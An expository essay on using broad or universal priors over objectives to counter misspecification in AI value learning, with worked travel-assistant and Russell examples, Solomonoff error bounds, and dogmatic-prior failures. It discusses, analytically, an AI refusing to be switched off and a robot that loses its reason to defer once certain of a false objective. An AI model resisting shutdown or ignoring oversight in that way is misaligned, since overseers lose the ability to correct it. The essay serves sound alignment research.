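# Broad and universal priors over objectives as a remedy for misspecification

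## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

An artificial agent that plans needs an objective, a rule that ranks the results of its actions. Theorists usually write the objective as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, or as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state along the way. Nobody has managed to write down an objective that captures everything people want, so one line of AI safety research has the agent learn the objective instead. The agent starts with a probability distribution over candidate objectives (the prior) and revises the probabilities as it observes what people do and say. Any objective the designers leave out starts at probability zero and stays there. One proposed remedy is a prior broad enough to leave nothing out, at the extreme one that covers every objective a computer program can express.

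Suppose a travel assistant learns its owner's tastes from her bookings, and its designers gave it two candidates, that she wants the cheapest trip or that she wants the most comfortable one. In fact she avoids flying because of the emissions, a motive the designers never considered. On her usual route the plane is cheaper and the train slightly more comfortable, and she takes the train ten times in a row. If someone who wants the cheapest trip would take the train one time in ten, and someone who wants comfort six times in ten, each booking multiplies the odds in favour of comfort by six. After ten bookings the odds are about 60 million to one. The next week an airline offers a flat bed at a good price, and the assistant books it. Someone who avoids flying would take the train, say, 95 times in a hundred, so that motive explains the ten bookings about a hundred times better than comfort does.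 The assistant still can't learn it, because each update multiplies a motive's existing probability, and this one started at zero.

### Bayes' rule over objectives

The rule behind the example is Bayes' rule. For an objective u and data D it reads:

P(u | D) = P(D | u) × P(u) / Σ P(D | u′) × P(u′)

P(u) is the prior weight of the objective. The sum in the denominator runs over the hypothesis class, the set of objectives to which the prior gives nonzero probability. P(D | u) is the observation model, or likelihood, which is the assumed probability of the person's behaviour or feedback if u were her objective. The figures of one in ten and six in ten above are an example of an observation model.

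Each of these can introduce errors. Poor prior weights are the mildest fault, because enough data can correct them. If the designers had given the emissions motive a prior probability of one in a thousand and split the rest evenly, it would have started about 500 to one behind comfort. Each train booking would have multiplied its odds against comfort by 0.95/0.6, so after twenty bookings it would have led by about 20 to one.

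A robot whose prior rules out the true objective can become certain of a false one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives an example in *Human Compatible* (2019). Harriet values a paperclip and a staple at amounts that add up to a dollar. A paperclip is worth 12¢ to her, but her robot, Robbie, is certain that it is worth between 25¢ and 75¢. Robbie offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses, because the clips are worth 48¢ to her and the staple 88¢. On every value Robbie's prior allows, though, refusing is a mistake. It loses her 25¢ if a clip is worth 25¢, and 50¢ if a clip is worth 30¢. Russell assumes that people make large errors exponentially less often than small ones, so 25¢ is the best available explanation of the refusal. Each further refusal makes Robbie more confident in 25¢, until it is certain of that false value.

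That certainty matters because, in Russell's scheme, a machine defers to people only while it is unsure what they want. Suppose Robbie is about to book Harriet a hotel, and he believes its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and +60. Booking at once has an expected value of +10. Explaining the plan and letting Harriet veto it has an expected value of +18, because she would block the 40 per cent of cases that are bad for her and the rest average +30. If Robbie were certain of the hotel's value, the veto would be worth nothing by his own calculation, whether his belief was true or false. Excluding the true objective therefore removes his incentive to ask when asking would have helped.

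The observation model can also be wrong, and then the learner may reject the true objective even though its hypothesis class includes it. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard family of methods for inferring objectives from behaviour, assumes that a person acts effectively to get what they want, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes. For example, the traveller's employer might list the train first on its booking form, and she might click the top line without reading further. Her ten bookings are then weak evidence about her preferences, and an assistant that treats them as considered choices will draw the wrong conclusion even if its candidates include her true objective. Widening the prior over objectives does not correct the observation model.

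### A pool of utility functions

The idea of an agent with a probability distribution over objectives goes back at least to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey started from I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly improve themselves until they far surpass people. What then happens to human values would depend on what the machines pursue. Dewey argued that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise a reward signal, would often give such machines goals that conflict with people's, because maximising expected reward is not a human goal. He proposed "value learners" instead. A value learner has a pool of possible utility functions and assigns each a probability based on its interaction history, the full record of what it has done and observed.

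The rule for choosing actions has an unusual feature. In simplified notation, the agent picks the action a that maximises

Σ P(h | past, a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

where the outer sum runs over possible future histories h and the inner one over utility functions U. The agent scores each future with the beliefs about utility that it would hold if that future came to pass, a point that *Value learners & wireheading* makes in plain words and illustrates with a drone that delivers sandwiches to a customer's home or workplace. Put numbers on the drone. If the customer is at work with probability 0.6, and a delivery counts 1 in the right place and 0 in the wrong one, flying straight to work has an expected value of 0.6. A telephone call that settles the question at a cost of 0.05 raises this to 0.95, because after the call the drone's beliefs will pick out the right address. The agent therefore seeks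 information about its objective without any separate instruction to do so.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes this as a step from machines that learn facts about the world to machines that also learn moral facts. A learner can check a rain forecast against the next day's weather, but it can't check a utility function by observing the correct one. Dewey acknowledges this in the abstract, writing that value learners can learn any initially unknown utility function provided that someone gives them "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about it. That idea is the observation model, which the designer has to supply.

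Dewey's scheme also needs a pool of candidate utility functions. LessWrong's wiki entry *Value Learning* compares his agent to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that plans with a prior over all computable environments, and describes Dewey's agent as considering all possible utility functions. The passage it quotes from Dewey mentions only "a pool of possible utility functions", which could contain three functions or infinitely many. The proposed universal prior is one way to fill the pool.

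### Program length as a prior

Infinitely many candidates cannot all have equal weight, since the weights must add up to no more than one. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, working on prediction, found a general way to share out the weight by giving more to simpler hypotheses. Simplicity is measured here by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a given reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine (in effect, a programming language). A string that repeats 01 for a million digits has low complexity because a program of a line or two can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself is likely to reproduce it. A universal prior gives each computable hypothesis a weight of about 2 to the power of minus its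 Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit halves the weight. The total cannot exceed one because the programs follow a coding rule under which no complete program is the beginning of another, as with telephone numbers.

Suppose that, for the travel assistant, the shortest program on some reference machine takes 15 bits for "cheapest trip", 20 bits for "most comfortable trip", and 30 bits for "comfortable, but avoid flying". Realistic programs would be far longer, but the arithmetic is the same at any scale. If we ignore every other program, twenty train bookings change the shares of belief as follows.

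| Objective | Program length | Prior weight | Chance of a train booking | Share at the start | Share after 20 bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 15 bits | 1 in 33,000 | 0.10 | 97% | about 0% |
| Most comfortable | 20 bits | 1 in a million | 0.60 | 3% | 9% |
| Comfortable, no flying | 30 bits | 1 in a billion | 0.95 | 0.003% | 91% |

The true objective starts ten bits behind comfort. Each booking provides about two-thirds of a bit of evidence in its favor, so it becomes more probable than comfort at the sixteenth booking. Solomonoff's theory includes a general bound on how much such a handicap can worsen predictions. Description lengths depend on the choice of reference machine, and no algorithm computes them exactly. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) calls both of these well-known problems.

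Broad and universal priors over objectives are attractive because they cover more of the preferences a person might have. Russell advises designers to "[a]lways allocate some probability, however small, to preferences that are logically possible", and he shows how quickly that becomes demanding. In his examples, a robot, Robbie, must learn the preferences of a human, Harriet. She might pay to be rid of staples, so the prior must allow negative prices, as a bell curve over all numbers would. She might value paperclips at 12¢ on weekdays and 80¢ at weekends, which no single number can describe. She might also care about the colour of the sky, while Robbie's list of climate concerns covers sea level, temperature, rainfall and several more. If an orange sky improved the listed items slightly, Robbie would turn it orange. Russell wants initial beliefs that leave room for an unbounded number of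 unknown attributes, so that when the known ones cannot explain a choice, the system searches for another. As of 2019 he knew of no working system that did this. In theory, a universal prior meets the demand. The weekday rule takes some extra bits to encode, and so does the preference about the sky, provided that the program's input describes the sky.

### Where the likelihoods come from

Alignment researchers debated online a stock example in which an AI weighs three utility functions, none of them the human's own, and refuses to let people switch it off. One participant objected that the example gave the true function zero probability from the start. He wrote that anyone who favours uncertainty over objectives would insist on a non-zero prior for the truth, and that such a prior is easy to describe in the abstract, since the Solomonoff prior over programs is one. He granted that building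 an agent that reasons with it might be intractably difficult, but treated that as a separate problem.

A reader was sceptical of the word "easy". The reader asked what the inputs and outputs of such a utility function are, and how to compute the likelihood ratios given the agent's camera images, its memories of its own actions, and a set of programs that each supposedly output the true utility.

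The objection is sound because learning objectives differs from predicting data. In Solomonoff's setting, each hypothesis is a program that predicts the data, so the program itself determines the likelihood. If it predicts 0101 and the next four digits are 0110, the hypothesis is wrong. A utility function instead assigns values to outcomes, such as 7.3 to a week in which the traveller goes to Lisbon by rail, and no camera image can confirm or contradict that value. Testing the function against data requires a further assumption about how a person with that utility function behaves, and the program length of utility functions doesn't determine which assumption to use. The travel table worked because its booking chances were supplied separately.

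One repair is to put the universal prior over pairs of an objective and a model of how the person acts on it. Each pair predicts behaviour, so Bayes' rule applies as in Solomonoff's setting. But the hypotheses are now pairs rather than objectives alone, and the data test each pair only as a whole.

### The case for breadth

The strongest argument for a broad prior is the asymmetry in the travel example. Including a thousand useless candidates means the learner needs more data, but the loss from omitting the right one has no limit. The learner's confidence rises either way, so it doesn't reveal the omission. Designers are also unlikely to know beforehand which candidate they will need. Harriet's sky, for example, gets left out because nobody thinks to mention it.

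Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, makes a related case in *What is ambitious value learning?* before arguing against the approach. Attempts to write a good specification by hand tend to fail, and even small errors can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at finding the correct hypothesis in a vast space when it has suitable data. Shah treats the question as one of definition, so hopelessly impractical schemes are allowed, including unlimited computing power and even placing people in simulated worlds with false memories so the learner can see what they would do. By that standard, it is no objection that nobody can compute a universal prior. Russell adds that the data are abundant, since books, films and broadcasts are almost entirely records of people doing things and of other people being upset about it.

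Breadth matters most when the agent optimises hard. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) describes the law as predicting that optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point worsens performance on the true objective. The paper proposes a measure of this effect and tests it in experiments. Comfort was a good proxy for what the traveller wanted while the train was also the comfortable choice, but it failed when the assistant found an option more comfortable than any she had turned down. An *AISC team report* from the research programme AI Safety Camp explains more generally that the best-scoring actions usually lie outside the region where designers have much data about true value, so the agent relies heavily on its prior there. If that prior includes only comfort and price, nothing in the agent's calculation counts against the flight. Including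 the emissions motive, even at modest weight, lowers the flight's expected value and gives a cautious agent a reason to ask.

In the limit, the argument implies that an ideal distribution over objectives would defeat Goodhart's law as far as the agent's knowledge allows, because it would already account for the ways a proxy overstates the truth. The *AISC team report* accepts this in theory but doubts that anyone can specify the distribution or compute the updates. Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* notes that strong guarantees for Bayesian methods often require realizability, meaning that the hypothesis class contains the truth. It also asks whether the true utility function is really sampled from the agent's distribution in any objective sense. A universal prior largely meets the realizability condition, since it excludes no computable objective. It has more trouble with the sampling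 question, because far from the data, the odds between a proxy and the true objective still depend largely on the lengths of the programs that encode them, and nobody has shown that human values occur at the rate those lengths imply.

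## What a universal prior guarantees

When realizability holds, a Bayesian mixture over the hypothesis class provably makes only a finite total error in predicting the data. Under a universal prior, realizability holds for every computable process, which includes almost anything that could plausibly generate the data. However, an agent that learns objectives needs more than prediction.

### The error bound

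Suppose the data arrive as a string of bits. Let μ be the process that generates them, so that μ(x) is the probability that the data begin with the string x. The universal mixture M averages the probabilities that all computable processes ν assign to x, with more weight on the simpler ones:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

No term in the sum is negative, and one of the terms belongs to μ itself. Hence, for every string x of any length,

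M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

Theorists call this property dominance, and the rest of the proof needs nothing else about M. Taking logarithms gives ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) × ln 2. The average of the left side over the strings that μ generates is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between μ and M, a standard measure of how much worse M fits the data than the truth does. The divergence over a long string equals the sum of the expected divergences at each bit, so all the predictions together share a fixed allowance of K(μ) × ln 2. If the next bit is 1 with true probability p, and the mixture gives it probability q, the divergence at that bit is at least 2(p − q)². The expected squared errors therefore satisfy

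Σ E[(p − q)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

however long the data run. One detail needs a repair. Some programs stop producing output, so M's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than one. Rescaling them only raises M, which leaves dominance intact. Solomonoff published the result in 1978. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the total as K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant. Their main term is twice as large because they count the error on both possible values of each bit.

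If μ takes 10,000 bits to describe, the total squared error is at most about 3,466. Over a million observations, the average squared error is then at most about 0.0035, so the typical gap between the predicted and true probabilities is at most about six percentage points. Over a billion observations, that limit falls to about 0.2 points. The bound is weak early on, because always predicting 50 per cent gives a squared error of at most 0.25 per bit, and the theorem's limit on the mixture's average error doesn't fall below that until about 13,900 observations.

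No other method could do much better in general. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives a counting argument that, for most processes, any method must make on the order of K(μ) errors. The theorem also does not specify when the errors occur. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that on a computable sequence the mixture's probability for the correct next bit approaches one more slowly than any computable function, so no computable schedule bounds the errors that remain.

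When the data are random, even a predictor that knows μ makes mistakes. Leike's bound on the mixture's extra mistakes grows with the square root of the number that this informed predictor makes, as does the bound in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. If K(μ) is 10,000 and the informed predictor gets 10 per cent of a billion bits wrong, Leike's formula allows at most about 2.4 million extra mistakes, or 0.24 per cent of the data. Rathmanner and Hutter add that the mixture's predictions about arbitrarily distant events also converge to the true ones, but this result doesn't bound the total error.

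### Only along the history that occurs

The theorem covers only the bits an agent observes, and these depend partly on the agent's own actions. Suppose the travel assistant only ever proposes trains, and the traveller has one of two possible motives: she avoids flying because of the emissions, or she likes the train because she can work on it. Under either motive, she accepts a train 95 times in a hundred. The assistant's predicted probabilities are therefore correct from the start, and her responses never change the odds between the motives. To learn which motive she has, the assistant would have to propose something to which the two motives predict different responses, such as a flight with a desk.

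Leike proves the corresponding result for agents and calls it on-policy value convergence. The agent's estimate of how well its current policy will do converges to the truth, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take can stay wrong forever. As *Exploration Potential* (2016) points out, the agent might therefore never learn the value of the best available policy.

An agent could propose the flight in order to find out. Dewey's value learner and Hutter's AIXI both seek information, but only while they expect to gain more than they lose by doing so. According to the software demonstration paper *AIXIjs* (2017), AIXI eventually treats its current policy as good enough and stops exploring. It can therefore fall short of the best policy indefinitely, and some choices of universal prior make this much worse.

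Leike reports that agents that maximise information rather than reward do learn about the actions they don't take, because all they do is explore. That is a poor model for an assistant, which would have to book flights the traveller hates in order to explore. Exploration can also put an agent in situations it can't recover from. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies an agent, Mentee, that learns alongside a mentor. If Mentee's predictions converge for both its own policy and the mentor's, it eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. This convergence still doesn't cover actions that neither of them takes.

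### Three places to put the prior

A "universal prior over objectives" can mean a prior over utility functions, over complete programs for the world and the person in it, or over predictors of feedback. The theorem applies to all three, but the allowance and what is predicted differ among them.

The original proposal puts the weights on utility functions and keeps the observation model fixed, so the mixture is Σ 2^(−K(u)) × P(D | u). If the person behaves as the observation model assumes for some true objective u*, the proof still holds with u* in place of μ, and the error bound depends only on the length of the objective. For the 30-bit objective "comfortable, but avoid flying", the total squared error in predicting the traveller's yes-or-no choices is at most about 10.4.

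A correct observation model also protects the true objective, u*, from elimination. The posterior weight of u* is its prior weight divided by the ratio of the mixture's probability for the data to the probability under u*. This ratio has an expected value of at most one at every stage, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand. With at least 99.9 per cent probability, then, the weight of u* never falls more than about ten bits below its starting value, for example from 2^(−30) to about 2^(−40). The argument does not guarantee that the weight will rise, and u* gains on its rivals only where they predict different behaviour.

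If the observation model is wrong, the true process may match no utility function in the class, and the bound on total error can then grow with the data. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that, for the bound to stay fixed, it is enough for some member of the class to have a bounded total divergence from the true process. Suppose the best available u loses 0.01 bits per observation because the traveller often clicks the top line of a form. After a million observations, the theorem allows 10,000 bits of error on top of K(u), and the average squared error can stay near 0.0035 no matter how much data arrives.

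Pairing each objective with a model of the person removes the dependence on a single observation model. In the fullest version, each hypothesis is a joint program that simulates the world, the person and her objective, and outputs everything the agent observes. The class then includes every computable account of how she clicks, errs or changes her mind. But the allowance now depends on the length of the whole program and applies to the agent's entire stream of observations. Suppose the joint program takes 10,000 bits and one observed bit in ten thousand is feedback from the traveller. A million observed bits then include a hundred bits of feedback, and the mixture could be badly wrong about all of them while using less than a thirtieth of its allowance of 3,466.

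Even perfect prediction by joint programs would not determine the objective. If two programs output the same observations, no amount of data changes their relative odds, even when their objectives differ, and many such pairs generally fit the same behaviour. The program that predicts best may also have no part identifiable as the objective. Some short programs might contain reasoners with aims of their own.

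The remaining option is to drop the objective and put the prior on programs that predict feedback, such as the traveller's rating of each trip. AIXI works this way, since its reward is part of each observation and it learns to predict the reward like everything else. The theorem then applies directly to what the hypotheses predict, and nobody has to supply an observation model. If the traveller gives low ratings whenever she is tired, the mixture learns to predict low ratings on tired evenings. But an agent that maximises predicted ratings will then avoid evening arrivals, whether or not she minds them. It will also rely on predictions for trips unlike any she has rated, and the theorem doesn't cover those predictions.

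### The cost of incomputability

The theorem assumes that the true process is computable, though it may be random. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a very weak assumption, and some violations of it do little harm. Leike gives the example of a coin whose probability of landing heads no program can calculate. The mixture never becomes accurate on every question about such a coin, but it still predicts the tosses well, because it includes coins with rational probabilities arbitrarily close to the true one.

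The prior itself is a bigger problem, because M is an infinite sum that no program can compute exactly. A program can approximate M from below by running more hypotheses for longer and adding their contributions as the outputs appear, but it can never calculate how much is still missing. Any agent people build will therefore use an approximation, whereas the theorem was proved for the exact mixture.

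In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) bound the extra error that approximation can introduce. If a predictor's total divergence from the exact mixture is at most η bits, its squared error in a particular environment μ can exceed the exact mixture's by an amount on the order of η × 2^K(μ). Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many environments no better worst-case bound is possible. For the 30-bit objective, a predictor only a thousandth of a bit from the mixture could have an extra error on the order of a million, while the exact mixture's total on the same measure is about 21.

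Their construction takes a history to which the mixture gives a probability of one in a billion and replaces the next million predictions with coin-flips. Under the mixture, this adds at most a thousandth of a bit to the expected loss, because the history is so unlikely. But if the person's behaviour produces that history, the next million predictions will be no better than chance.

Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the penalty is only on the order of η, and Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why trained models do well on broad benchmarks and badly on rare cases. The average is little help to a designer who wants a universal prior to cover unanticipated motives. A particular person is a single environment, and a motive with a long description has a small weight by construction, so even a good approximation can fail badly on it.

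One computable alternative, the speed prior, penalises programs for running time as well as length. According to Leike, its guarantee covers only processes that a program can estimate in polynomial time, and the bound on its errors grows with the logarithm of the amount of data instead of staying fixed.

### Agents outside their own hypothesis class

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that an agent that plans with the exact mixture is harder to compute than the environments it considers. Its hypothesis class therefore excludes any world that includes such an agent. AIXI avoids part of this problem by treating its actions as inputs from outside the world, like a player's inputs to a video game. The problem returns if the world contains another such agent, or if the hypotheses must account for the agent's own choices. A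 joint program for the traveller, her world and the assistant that books her trips would have to account for the assistant's choices.

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct fix, a single universal distribution over the whole record of actions and observations. They test it on a simple world that echoes each of the agent's actions. For some sequences of actions, the distribution never learns to predict the echo reliably. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one solves the problem for all deterministic worlds, but it isn't known whether anything similar holds for worlds with chance. The failure also requires adversarially chosen actions, and they don't know whether the agent's own policy would ever produce such a sequence.

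A more thorough repair enlarges the hypothesis class until it includes the agent. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this in 2015 with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same device. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses whole universes that contain the agent as hypotheses, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its new oracle determines whether the universal mixture gives the next bit a probability above p, where the mixture ranges over programs that may consult this oracle. The paper's main technical result is that a consistent oracle exists despite this circular definition. Dominance then holds for universes that contain such agents, so an agent's predictions of itself and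 of others like it converge to the truth.

Every agent that uses the new oracle must have the same prior, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so it can plan only finitely many steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning, but they arbitrarily assign the probability of programs that never finish. Neither oracle is computable, although a program can approach one particular reflective oracle in the limit.

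These agents also treat their own actions as evidence about the universe they are in. An assistant built this way could change its beliefs about what a traveller wants because it booked her a train, before she has responded. Convergence still applies only to the history that occurs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that groups of their agents settle into a state in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. They warn that, without deliberate exploration, beliefs about courses of action nobody takes can remain wrong.

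## How the programming language and the description of the world shape the prior

Kolmogorov complexity measures program length on a reference machine, so changing the machine changes the weights in a universal prior. The weights also depend on how the agent describes the world, and the designer has to choose both the machine and the description.

### The invariance theorem

A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter. Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can run any program, it can run an interpreter for V, and the shortest such interpreter has some length K_U(V). Put that interpreter in front of V's shortest program for an object x, and the result is a program for x on U. Therefore

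K_U(x) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(x)

The same argument works with the machines swapped, so the two complexities of x differ by at most c, the length of the longer interpreter, and c does not depend on x.

The constant can be large enough to decide what an agent believes. Suppose a travel firm writes its assistant's candidate objectives in a language with built-in words for price, journey time and seat width, but none for emissions. Defining emissions adds 300 bits to "comfortable, but avoid flying" and nothing to "most comfortable trip". If the traveller's true objective is the first, the prior odds against it grow by a factor of 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Each train booking provides about two-thirds of a bit of evidence for it, so the assistant needs about 450 extra bookings to offset the 300 bits, which takes nearly 38 years at one trip a month.

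If c is 300, the odds could change by a factor of 2^600 in the worst case, because one objective could become 300 bits shorter while its rival became 300 bits longer. Li and Teng derive the same factor, 4^c, as the limit on how much a single hypothesis's weight can change once the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

Theorists often treat the constant as harmless because its effect vanishes in the long run. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the complexities per symbol converge when two machines are fixed and the sequence grows, but that the gap "can be literally anything" when the sequence is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards. A person's objective is like the fixed sequence, since it is one finite object and doesn't grow with the data.

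Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. Suppose s is the record of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine gives s a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. A second machine prints s when its input is 0, and when its input starts with 1, it runs the rest on the ordinary machine. This second machine is universal, and it gives s a probability above one half. By the same construction, a universal prior over objectives can give any chosen computable utility function a probability above one half.

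### Universal priors that ruin an agent

The choice of machine raises the bound on a predictor's total error by at most a fixed amount. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI, which acts as well as predicts, has no comparable guarantee. The paper constructs two universal priors under which AIXI fails badly.

The indifference prior makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Its reference machine reads m bits at the start of every program, and it reverses the agent's choice between two actions at each step where the bit is 1. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so each action is as likely to reach the world reversed as unreversed, and what the agent expects to see doesn't depend on what it does. This machine is peculiar because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and an agent that cared about more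 steps would need a different one.

The dogmatic prior is more troubling. It can be built to favour any computable policy. It gives about 1 per cent of the weight to the ordinary universal mixture and about 99 per cent to a world that behaves as the mixture predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this zero-reward state hell. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects at most about 0.01 from departing, even if the ordinary mixture predicts a high reward. It keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Experience can't correct this, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations while the agent follows the policy, and their odds never change.

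In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogma that gets only every third bit right limits AIXI to an average reward of one third, while random guessing would average one half. The threat works only on an agent that looks ahead, so AIXI predicts well under any universal prior if it considers only the next reward.

Requiring the machines to have short interpreters for one another doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to run ordinary programs when the threshold is 0.01. In the other direction, the number of extra bits grows with the length of the policy, but "do nothing" is a short policy. They also point out that such a requirement only moves the arbitrary choice to the machine used for comparison.

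These constructions undermine the claims that AIXI is optimal. One claim uses Legg-Hutter intelligence, an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score under its own prior, but AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under a different prior. Conversely, there is a universal prior under which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, because for any two different policies there is an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second when their actions first differ.

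Adding deliberate exploration helps. Leike and Hutter describe an agent, BayesExp, that explores in this way. Whichever machine defines the prior, its average performance approaches the best achievable from its current situation. To achieve this, it must take actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where its actions make little difference.

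### A dogmatic prior over objectives

Leike and Hutter's proof is about environments, but a similar construction should work for an agent that learns objectives. The argument below is an inference from their proof, not a published result.

For a value learner of Dewey's kind, with utilities between 0 and 1, and a routine such as "propose only trains", each objective u has a twin that agrees with u as long as the assistant keeps to the routine and gives 0 to any history in which it departs. Every twin is computable, so every universal prior includes it. Some reference machine gives the twins 99 per cent of the weight and the originals 1 per cent. The resulting prior is still universal, and the weight of each original falls by less than seven bits. While the assistant proposes only trains, the traveller's replies are equally probable under an objective and its twin, so they don't change the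 99-to-1 odds, and proposing anything else has an expected utility of at most 0.01. If the routine includes never asking questions, the assistant also has no reason to ask.

Unlike AIXI's environment, the traveller can speak up. If she asks for a flight unprompted, a twin that values every flight at 0 explains her request badly, so the originals gain probability. A more careful dogmatic prior could exempt whatever she requests. The assistant would then do as she asks but never suggest anything new, which is a much milder failure. The serious version threatens learners whose only evidence is people's replies to the learners' own proposals.

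No designer would choose such a machine on purpose, but universality doesn't rule it out, so any protection for the learner must come from the choice of language.

### The search for a natural machine

If one machine were the natural choice, these problems would be less serious. Müller looked for such a machine by asking how easily machines emulate one another. His machine with the built-in million tosses needs only one bit to emulate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate it. Unnatural machines seem hard to emulate, so he defined a random walk over all universal machines, in which each machine reads random bits and turns into whichever universal machine those bits make it emulate. If the walk settled into a stable distribution, the share of time spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is.

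The random walk between universal machines does not settle into a stable distribution. Müller constructed a chain of universal machines in which the i-th turns into the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts on the chain has at least about a 29 per cent chance of staying on it forever. Some restricted families of machines do have stable distributions, but someone has to choose the family.

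He also gives a more general reason for pessimism. Applying a computable one-to-one relabelling of the outputs to a whole family of machines preserves all its emulation properties, so no criterion based only on emulation can favour the original family over the relabelled one. Relabelling outputs amounts to renaming the things they describe. For example, a physicist who encodes the state of a gas as a string may list positions before velocities or the other way round, and the theory of computation gives no reason to choose either order. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail.

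Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid the choice. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a prior over all these machines yields the same class of priors as single machines do, so someone still has to choose the weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a convention in which everyone agrees on one minimal machine and uses interpreters to write in their preferred languages. This keeps the constants small and easy to inspect, which is somewhat useful to engineers who want to compare systems. But agreeing on a machine does not make a group's prior over human objectives any more accurate.

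A physicist's reply, in *Realism about the external world* (2026), is to count as predictions only results that hold for every universal machine. That suits a theory of what happens in the limit, but an assistant deciding whether to book a flat bed next week needs the relative odds of two motives now, and those depend on the machine.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth examines two standard defences of universal priors and argues that they conflict. He illustrates language dependence with a string of ten zeros. In Python, the shortest program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a "gruesome" language, with the second pattern built in, the second program is shorter, so the prior predicts a one. An objective can be gruesome in the same way, since "avoid flying until the end of the year, then prefer it" fits every booking so far just as well as "avoid flying"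 does.

The first defence is that universal priors converge. Any two of them dominate each other, so neither rules out a sequence that the other allows. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that their forecasts merge as data accumulate, except on sequences to which the priors give probability zero. Neth grants for the sake of argument that this provides some kind of objectivity, but it does not help in the short run. An assistant that books January's trip in November has to choose between the two motives before the data can distinguish them. Two priors that agree on every forecast can still disagree about the objective.

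The other defence is that nobody needs to compute a universal prior exactly, because a time-limited search for short programs can approximate it.

The conflict comes from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, yet the predictor never does better than guessing and gives the whole sequence probability zero. Two computable approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, so one may rule out what the other allows, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that a prior that allows what another rules out must give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement. Designers could permit only approximations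 that give probability zero to the same sequences, but they would then rule out some computable patterns in advance, which a universal prior was meant to avoid.

A defender might say that the incomputable prior is the agent's real belief and the approximation is only a tool for calculation. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold beliefs it could never represent or act on.

Sterkenburg adds that almost any prediction method counts as an approximation of a universal prior. For any computable method, one can design a universal machine that emulates only that method when the search is kept within certain finite limits. By this standard, the travel assistant with only "cheapest" and "most comfortable" among its candidates approximates a universal prior. He concludes that the advice to approximate such a prior means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that any reason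 to prefer one approximation looks like a reason to prefer a particular set of assumptions.

Li and Teng offer some reassurance for the average case. Suppose a predictor comes within η of the mixture defined by one machine. For any amount of data, its average error over environments drawn from another machine's prior exceeds that of the other machine's own mixture by an amount on the order of c + 4^c × η. But if c is 10, 4^c is about a million, so η must be below a millionth to keep that term small. If c is 300, the factor is about 4 × 10^180, and the guarantee is useless in practice.

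### What a utility function takes as input

Even with the machine fixed, the length of an objective depends on how the world is described, because a utility function is a program that takes that description as input. "Avoid emissions" may be short if the input is an itinerary that lists each vehicle and its fuel. If the input is the raw pixels of the assistant's screen, the program needs extra code to recognise a booking, identify the aircraft, and work out what it burns.

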